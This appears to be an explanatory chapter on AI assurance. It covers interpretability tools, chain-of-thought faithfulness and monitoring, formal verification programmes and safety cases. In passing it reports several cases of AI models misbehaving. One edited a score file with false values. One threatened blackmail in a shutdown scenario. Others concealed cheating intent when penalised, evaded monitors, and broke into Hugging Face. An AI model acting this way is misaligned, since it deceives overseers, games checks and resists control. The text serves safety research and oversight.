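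These uses also depend more on the explanation being faithful than advising a credit officer does. An applicant who receives a false reason will correct the wrong record or work towards a higher income that would not have helped. Someone holding the bank to account must also rely on an explanation that the bank chose. A regulator who could run the model would be in a stronger position. By changing only the race or gender in real applicants' files and checking whether the decision changed, the regulator could probably expose even a model like the ones Slack and colleagues built.

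## Inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning

A regulator who runs a bank's model sees only its inputs and outputs. The developer of a large language model can also examine the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, which is the work of interpretability research. The developer can read the model's chain of thought too, which is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act.

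Inspecting a model's internal workings or its written reasoning could add to test results, which only show what the model did in the cases somebody tried. If the pneumonia team had been able to read its network, it could have searched directly for patterns like the asthma one. An agent's written reasoning might reveal a plan to break into a server before the agent acts on it. Both benefits depend on getting a true account of what the model is doing.

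### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each hold a number. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so it is hard to say what each one stands for. The usual explanation is that a model stores each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that these patterns overlap, so the model can store more concepts than it has neurons.

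Suppose a layer had only two neurons and had to record three concepts. "Texas" could switch on the first neuron, "capital" the second, and "rabbit" both. When both are on, nobody can tell whether the text is about a rabbit or the capital of Texas. Such confusions are rare if each text involves only a few of the possible concepts, so the overlap does little harm to the model's performance, but it makes the model very hard for people to understand.

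Anthropic's researchers deal with this by training a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Their second network has 30 million units called features. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons with few features active at a time, because its training minimises, in outline,

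(difference from the original output) + λ × (amount of feature activity)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the network to use few features. The researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The method can misread a model. In the two-neuron layer, it would tend to report one feature, "rabbit", even if the text was about the capital of Texas.

Next, the researchers trace how the features influence one another on a particular prompt. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer, remove the weak connections, and group features with similar labels. The resulting diagram describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or strengthen the corresponding patterns in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

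For example, the model correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have memorised the pairing or identified the state first. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

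The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of the computation that determines which earlier words the model draws on. This success rate is good for a new scientific method but poor for showing that a model is safe, because nobody knows in advance whether the method will be able to explain a dangerous behaviour.

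### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something narrower: patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

word scores = W · J_ℓ · h_ℓ

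Here h_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ, h_final is that at the last layer, and W is the model's table for turning the final activity into word scores. The formula omits a scaling step. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would alter the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. E averages this over a thousand text samples, which removes the peculiarities of any one text and leaves a general disposition to say the word.

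The highest-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers asked a Claude model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens before the model answered 8. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, it answered 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency together, so these answers seem to draw on a shared pattern.

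Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of these patterns the J-space. They tested how much it matters by having a model silently choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. They then replaced one part or the other with the corresponding part for a different item, at equal strength. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space part, but in only 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

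However, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity, and much of what the model does bypasses it. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), removing the J-space's contents reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, but the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. An inspector who relied on the lens could therefore miss what a model does automatically. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

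### What developers use these methods for

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results. For its Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, Anthropic used interpretability mainly to investigate puzzling behaviour found in testing and to check whether the model behaved worse when researchers suppressed internal signs that it had recognised a test.

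Anthropic later illustrated both uses with the lens. In a scenario from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anyone who compared the file with the real results could have caught the false values, but the lens adds evidence about whether they were a mistake or a deception.

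The second example used a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test. However, suppressing the pattern for "fictional" also makes a model less likely to write that a scene is fictional, and this alone may change how it acts.

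Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises this objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. His team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and obtained similar though generally weaker results. Its attempts to repeat the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the team made errors or because the model was less capable. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model than for confirming it, because the lens will miss things and raise many false alarms.

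### Why written reasoning might reveal a model's reasons

Reading a chain of thought requires none of these tools. It can also be informative, because a model has a fixed number of layers and so can complete only a limited number of steps before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. If a model could complete only three steps without writing anything, it would have to write down intermediate results for a thirty-step plan, and a person or another model could read them.

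A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is about 92, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned in training to add and, separately, to produce explanations like those people write.

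In another case, the model had to compute the cosine of 23,423 radians, which it can't do without a calculator. The prompt included an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model wrote out a calculation that reached this answer, but tracing showed that it had started from the user's figure and worked backwards to choose an intermediate step that would fit. A reader who saw only the written calculation would have taken it for an independent check.

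### How often models mention what influenced them

A chain of thought is faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. Researchers can partly test this by adding a hint to a question, for example that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model changes its answer to A, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported such tests in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Suppose a bank uses a language model to review loan files, and a manager's note suggesting refusal changes the model's recommendation in 100 of them. At the lower rate, someone checking the reasoning would learn of the note's influence in 25 files. In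 the other 75, the reasoning might discuss income and debts sensibly without mentioning the note.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, which described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a version of the model without the special training for reasoning. The two studies used different cues, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they show that a model has no single rate of faithfulness. The rate can vary greatly with the cue's content. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful cues in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

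*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. This evidence doesn't depend on planted hints, which are artificial and which, a critic could say, models usually have no reason to mention.

### From faithfulness to monitoring

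An overseer may need only enough of a model's reasoning to detect the behaviour that matters. Someone guarding a bank's computers, for example, needs to know whether an agent is planning an attack, but not how it does arithmetic. Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if it makes this detection possible. The hint studies may underestimate monitorability, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, whereas a complicated attack takes many steps, which the model may need to write out.

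In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. Training a model to write acceptable reasoning can therefore remove the evidence a developer needs to detect cheating.

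About 40 researchers from rival companies, universities and safety organisations joined Korbak, Balesni and colleagues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) to defend monitoring a model's written reasoning and warn that developers could lose the ability to do it. They included both Nanda and Dan Hendrycks, a prominent critic of interpretability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that difficult tasks force a model to put its reasoning into text, but changes in training could make that text less informative, and new designs could let models reason in numbers that never become words. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

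*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes measuring legibility, which is how well a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer is in the text. Both are easy to check with another language model. Neither can show that the written reasoning led to the answer. If a model explained adding 36 and 59 by the school method, the explanation would score well on both measures even if the model had computed the sum another way.

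By September 2026, this concern had arisen in practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors.

Those findings make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence of good behaviour, because a model that can keep information out of the text may produce a clean one whether or not it behaves well. They do not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use, since they come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their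 reasoning.

Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared this would set a precedent, with competitors extending the technique until models' reasoning became unreadable, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A company has little reason to accept a less capable model to keep its reasoning readable if its rivals do not.

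### How much interpretability can deliver

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025. He thought that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems work. He expected interpretability to mature within five to ten years, which might be too late, so he wanted companies and governments to speed it up. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

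Amodei thinks that looking inside a model might let developers find the dangerous knowledge it has and systematically block the tricks people use to extract it. At present, developers discover each trick only when somebody tries it. He also expects better interpretability to allow models to be used in areas such as high-stakes finance, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. Anthropic would profit from such uses, so his optimism about the method should be examined closely, although his warning about timing does not depend on that optimism.

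Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the project's goal is probably impossible. The behaviour of complex systems such as brains and the weather arises from a huge number of small interactions, and meteorologists forecast storms without following each molecule. Models have billions of weights, and they argue that any set of mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand would probably leave out much of what determines a model's behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from larger patterns across the whole network, such as those associated with honesty, and study how these affect what the model does.

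This argument is strong against the hope of a complete account but weaker against partial ones, because a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without a theory of the brain. The Jacobian lens is also fairly close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it reads broad patterns without explaining how the model computes them. But a partial account cannot show that a model has no dangerous tendencies, because it may miss some. The lens covers less than a tenth of the model's activity.

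Nanda, who helped found the field, has become more cautious about it. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious version probably dead. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several layers of defence.

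Combining detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, monitoring of written reasoning misses 30 per cent, and internal inspection misses 50 per cent. If these failures are independent, all three methods together miss 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 per cent. If the dangerous models that pass the tests also write harmless reasoning and are hard to inspect internally, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent. Internal inspection can miss half of all dangerous models and still be worth including if it catches those that the other two methods miss.

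Nanda's team has changed its work accordingly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes giving up the aim of complete understanding in favour of methods that researchers can test on today's models through concrete tasks. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had been converted to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression like the one in the pneumonia project, trained on a model's internal activity to recognise something such as a harmful request. It can work well even if nobody knows how the model produced that activity.

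### What a claim to understand must predict

People who use a probe can measure how often it is right. Researchers should test claims to understand a model in the same way, because a plausible diagram may be no more faithful than a plausible chain of thought. Someone who makes such a claim should be able to predict how the model will behave on inputs that weren't used to develop the explanation, including which ones the model will fail on, and what will happen when researchers change its internal activity.

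The cosine example passed a small test of this kind. The tracing implied that the model took its cosine answer from the user's hint but calculated the answer to an easier problem, the square root of 0.64. Changing the hint should therefore change the cosine answer but not the square root. Lindsey and colleagues varied the hint and found this result. However, they already had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would lack.

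The predictions also have to be better than those of someone who has only watched the model's behaviour. In his 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie claims that for almost any practical purpose there is probably a better method that doesn't use interpretability. If an auditor could predict the model's mistakes just as well by asking it a hundred questions, the diagrams would add nothing to the assurance.

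A method for detecting deception also needs known rates of misses and false alarms. Suppose a lens flags 90 per cent of deceptive transcripts and 5 per cent of honest ones, and one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. Of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the lens flags 90 of them, but it also flags 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. The lens would still reduce the number of transcripts investigators have to check from 100,000 to about 5,000, but they could not treat a flag as proof.

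Researchers can measure how often inspections miss faults by planting faults in a model and asking others to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data and found the goal, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not. Some of the successful teams' evidence came from searching the training data, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. The experiment also included only the one faulty model, so it could not measure how often teams would report a fault in a sound one.

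## Formal proofs and safety cases

Inspectors who find nothing wrong inside a model may have missed a fault. A mathematical proof can rule out a fault if someone can define it precisely and the system is simple enough to analyse. Few claims about frontier models meet both conditions. Developers have therefore borrowed a less strict method, the safety case, from older industries such as nuclear power. A safety case can combine proofs, tests and judgement in one argument.

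### What a proof about a network establishes

If a single neuron outputs 2a − b, and the inputs a and b each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, its output is lowest when a is 0.9 and b is 1.1, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7. It is highest when a is 1.1 and b is 0.9, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The output therefore can never fall below 0.5. This proof covers every pair of inputs in the range, whereas a series of tests without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

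The proof does not cover inputs outside the range. If a were 0.5 and b were 1.1, the output would be −0.1. The proof also does not show that 0.5 was the right limit.

A program called a verifier can carry such ranges from layer to layer through a whole network. Suppose a second neuron computes 2b − a, which also lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the next layer adds the two outputs. Adding the ranges gives 1.4 to 2.6. But (2a − b) + (2b − a) equals a + b, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The calculated range is too wide because the two neurons can't reach their lowest values together, since the first is lowest when a is small and the second when a is large. The true output always lies within the calculated range, so the method is safe to use, but it cannot prove that the sum stays above 1.5, even though it does. Over many layers, the excess can grow until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

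Exact methods split the problem into cases. Many networks replace every negative sum with zero, so each neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern the network reduces to a linear formula. If n neurons could be in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Their verifier, Reluplex, could skip most of the patterns in practice. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advised unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and some proofs still took many hours.

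Later verifiers split cases only where the ranges are too wide, and have handled image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually prove that, for one particular image, no pixel change below a certain size will alter the label. Such a proof protects against attackers who make tiny changes to the image, but it does not show that the label was right or that the network would recognise the same object from another angle.

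Formal proofs about modern language models, most of which are transformers, remain far out of reach. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes two lines of work that still operate on small models because proof techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. In one, Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers, and used an explanation of how the models do this to prove a lower limit on their accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. Without any understanding, a prover has to run the model on every possible input, which is infeasible for a model that reads whole documents.

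### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to get guarantees without a complete account of the AI's internal workings. The co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* included Russell and Tegmark, who had put verification on the 2015 research agenda, and Zhi-Xuan, the critic of preferences. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world outside it, including what is uncertain.
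- A safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that others can check.

The guarantee can take the form

P(harm | the AI's plan, world model) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest probability of harm that people are willing to accept. In one version of the idea, a "gatekeeper" lets a plan through only if it comes with a valid certificate, and otherwise hands control to a simpler backup system.

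Suppose an AI helps to keep the frequency of a power grid close to 50 hertz, and the specification says that it must never stray by more than 0.2. Let d be the size of the present deviation. If the world model implies that the deviation a second later is at most

0.8 × d + 0.04

then a deviation of 0.2 or less leads to one of at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2. A grid that starts within the limit therefore stays within it for ever. Finding a controller with this property may take a huge search, but checking the certificate takes one line of arithmetic. An opaque and untrusted AI can do the search, because a small, trusted checker will reject a wrong proof.

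The guarantee depends on disturbances staying within 0.04, the largest the modellers allowed for. If a power station fails and the disturbance is 0.1, the deviation can reach 0.26. The proof would still be correct, but it would not cover this failure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee given specified assumptions, and concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

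Proponents reply that a world model does not have to be exact. Modellers can allow for disturbances larger than any on record, or require the proof to hold in several rival models. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British programme discussed below, Ammann also wants monitors that raise an alarm when events depart from the model's predictions. These are good answers for a power grid, which engineers understand well and measure constantly, but weaker ones for a general assistant. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that the threats people fear most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough for a proof.

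Many harms are also hard to specify. Frequency can be measured, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot has manipulated someone, and even a simple requirement can go wrong, as with the robot vacuum cleaner from the 2015 article. Proponents answer that a specification could cover a few grave outcomes in one field of use rather than all human values, and Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. This is reasonable, but it limits the proposal to systems with a narrow job. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. Outsiders would also need reason to believe that a certificate applies to the version of the system they are dealing with.

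### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy and clinical trials, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

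ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million strand that was to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems such as energy networks. One reason it gives on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, is that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available; a gatekeeper offers little protection from a model that anyone can use without it.

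Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now puts the £18 million towards tools that let fleets of AI agents write software and proofs that it is correct, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

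There is better evidence for this kind of proof than for proofs about networks. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its developers proved in 2009 that the code matches its specification. According to Ammann, components like seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers in a DARPA programme, including aboard a helicopter. The obstacle is the amount of work required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and at that rate a proof for a million lines would take about 2,300. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with size, so the true figure would probably be higher. AI could reduce this work more easily than it could improve most other parts of assurance, because a proof checker will catch the AI's mistakes.

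By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals continuously, according to a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Funded teams will build security software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call.

The new course is sensible because people can model software more exactly than any other part of the world. But it changes what success would mean. A verified firewall might keep an AI attacker out of a power station without showing whether an AI agent already working there will follow its instructions.

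### AI Quantified

DARPA's AI Quantified programme still focuses on the models themselves, and seeks mathematics that can predict from a test result what a model will do in untested cases. According to the programme's page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, current evaluations give AI systems quizzes like those for people, although there is no reason to believe that a system would answer a question the same way after a simple rewording.

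DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work into three levels. Researchers start with specific problems, then look for the skills that a class of problems shares, and finally try to predict which model design will suit a class. One tool it suggests is a limit on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 0.9 and chooses it whenever the score is above 0.5. If the score can change by at most four times the size of a change in the input, the model will still choose the right answer after any input change smaller than 0.1.

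A multiplier that is both valid and small is hard to find. A simple method multiplies together the limits of the separate layers. If each of ten layers could double a change, the multiplier would be 1,024, and the guarantee would cover only changes smaller than about 0.0004. Language poses a further problem because a harmless rewording can change the model's inputs a great deal, while adding the word "not" changes few of them.

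Some teams in the programme develop theories and others, such as the software company Kitware, test them. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that DARPA gave the company a $3.7 million contract to check the theorists' predictions on large datasets and full-scale models. *MAGNET*, Kitware's paper about its testing toolkit of the same name, proposes cards that record each claim and its assumptions, so that a tester can see whether the guarantee holds where it should.

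DARPA's target for specific problems is a prediction within 5 per cent of the test value. If a model's accuracy on unseen questions is 90 per cent, a prediction of 86 per cent would pass. Meeting this target would be a real advance on current practice. But the prediction is of average performance, so it does not rule out a rare disaster in the way that the proof about the neuron ruled out an output below 0.5.

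The programme was planned as two 18-month phases starting in January 2025, so the first should have ended around July 2026. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), published at the end of August 2026, describes a workshop in Seoul and recent work using AI to translate the programme's theories into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. It reports no guarantee that has held up on a full-scale model.

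### What a safety case contains

A hospital cannot wait for such guarantees before deciding whether to use its triage tool. It could instead make a safety case, which uses the available evidence to argue that the tool is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend them to AI developers and their regulators, and note that they are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

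The argument in a safety case starts from a main claim, such as "This tool is safe enough to rank adult patients in our emergency department, with nurses free to overrule it, until its software next changes." Its writers break the claim down into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They must also explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together are enough to support the main claim.

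| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the argument must also establish |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks urgent patients near the top | A controlled trial | The trial's patients resemble this hospital's |
| It stays accurate over time | Monthly results by age and language | Staff would notice a decline before it hurt many people |
| Nurses catch dangerous rankings | Wrong rankings slipped into the list on ordinary shifts | They catch the tool's own mistakes as often as planted ones |
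| Anyone with dangerously low oxygen goes to the top | A formal proof about the code for this rule | The sensor works and the limit is right |
| The department copes when the tool breaks down | Drills with the tool switched off | A drill on a quiet morning predicts a busy night |

The proof in the fourth row concerns a simple rule that overrides the opaque model, so engineers can verify the rule without understanding the model. The third column contains most of the judgement. Without that column, the hospital would have a list of documents but no argument connecting them to safety.

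Doubts add up quickly in such an argument. Suppose the hospital is 95 per cent sure of each of the five sub-claims, needs all of them, and has independent reasons to doubt each. Its confidence in the whole is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole, it would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each part. With 50 sub-claims at 95 per cent, confidence would fall to about 8 per cent.

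The doubts may not be independent. If all five had a single cause, such as a dishonest manufacturer, confidence in the whole argument could be as high as 95 per cent. If no two sub-claims could be false together, it would be 75 per cent, the lowest possible figure. The remaining 23 per cent doubt is the chance that part of the argument is false, not the chance that a patient dies. The consequences depend on which part is false and whether anything else would catch the problem.

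### Nimrod and the argument over safety cases

Britain has used safety cases for decades. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit one. The reasoning was that an operator who has to explain why a platform is safe will understand its dangers better than one who only follows the inspector's rules.

A safety case can miss a serious danger, as the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft did. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had recently completed the safety case, which should have identified this danger.

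Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been badly done from beginning to end. The people working on it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, stopped this. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

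Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, concluded in 2011 that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should instead look for ways the system could be dangerous. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other ways of certifying a system.

Assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby think a better kind of safety case can counter confirmation bias. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the writers must look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. They must refute each one with evidence, change the system, or openly record it as a remaining doubt. A reviewer can also build a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

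They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. Suppose nurses would praise 90 per cent of safe triage tools, but also 85 per cent of unsafe ones. A manager who was 50 per cent sure that a tool was safe should be only 51 per cent sure after hearing their praise. If 90 per cent of safe tools and 10 per cent of unsafe ones would pass a controlled trial, a pass should raise her confidence to 90 per cent. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were more like the nurses' praise than the trial, because an aircraft with a rare but fatal fault could easily have the same record.

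In principle, this answers Leveson's first objection, since looking for defeaters is very close to what she wants engineers to do. It deals less convincingly with how organisations behave, because a team that is sure its aircraft is safe can write weak defeaters and refute them all. Her objection about the lack of comparative evidence also remains unanswered.

### How AI developers and the UK's institute use them

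The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has mostly used safety cases to find out what evidence developers would need. It cannot require a company to produce a safety case. The institute and outside researchers have published outlines for several kinds of safety argument.

An inability case, outlined in 2024 for cyberattacks, is an argument that a model is too weak to cause the harm. To make it, a developer describes the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model fails those tasks even when testers try hard to make it succeed. This is the simplest argument, but a developer can no longer use it once a model passes the tests.

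A control case allows for a model that is both capable and badly motivated. The example in the institute's 2025 outline is an agent that might leak secret data from inside an AI company. Testers make the model behave as harmfully and cleverly as possible, and the developer argues that its monitoring and restrictions would still prevent a leak. The argument works only if the testers' attacks are at least as good as anything the model would attempt on its own.

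A trustworthiness case has to show that the model would not try to cause harm even if it could. A 2025 outline of such a case relies on debate, in which developers train a model by having copies of it argue against each other, aiming to make honesty the winning strategy. The outline identifies research that would have to succeed before anyone could complete the argument.

Companies have begun to write similar documents. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of serious sabotage by its models was very low but not completely negligible. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply established safety assurance methods to frontier AI and find significant limitations in current safety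 cases. They illustrate their approach with a safety case that covers both models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most of these arguments are about whether to release or use a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to ask whether training a model was safe. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and tested its safeguards. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.

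On 28 September OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

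The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests. A run may not continue if this recognition exceeds set limits. The automated systems that score a model should not see its chain of thought, because OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to conceal it. Developers should also use versions of the model from the current run to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains. Records of agents' actions should be stored where nobody can alter them.

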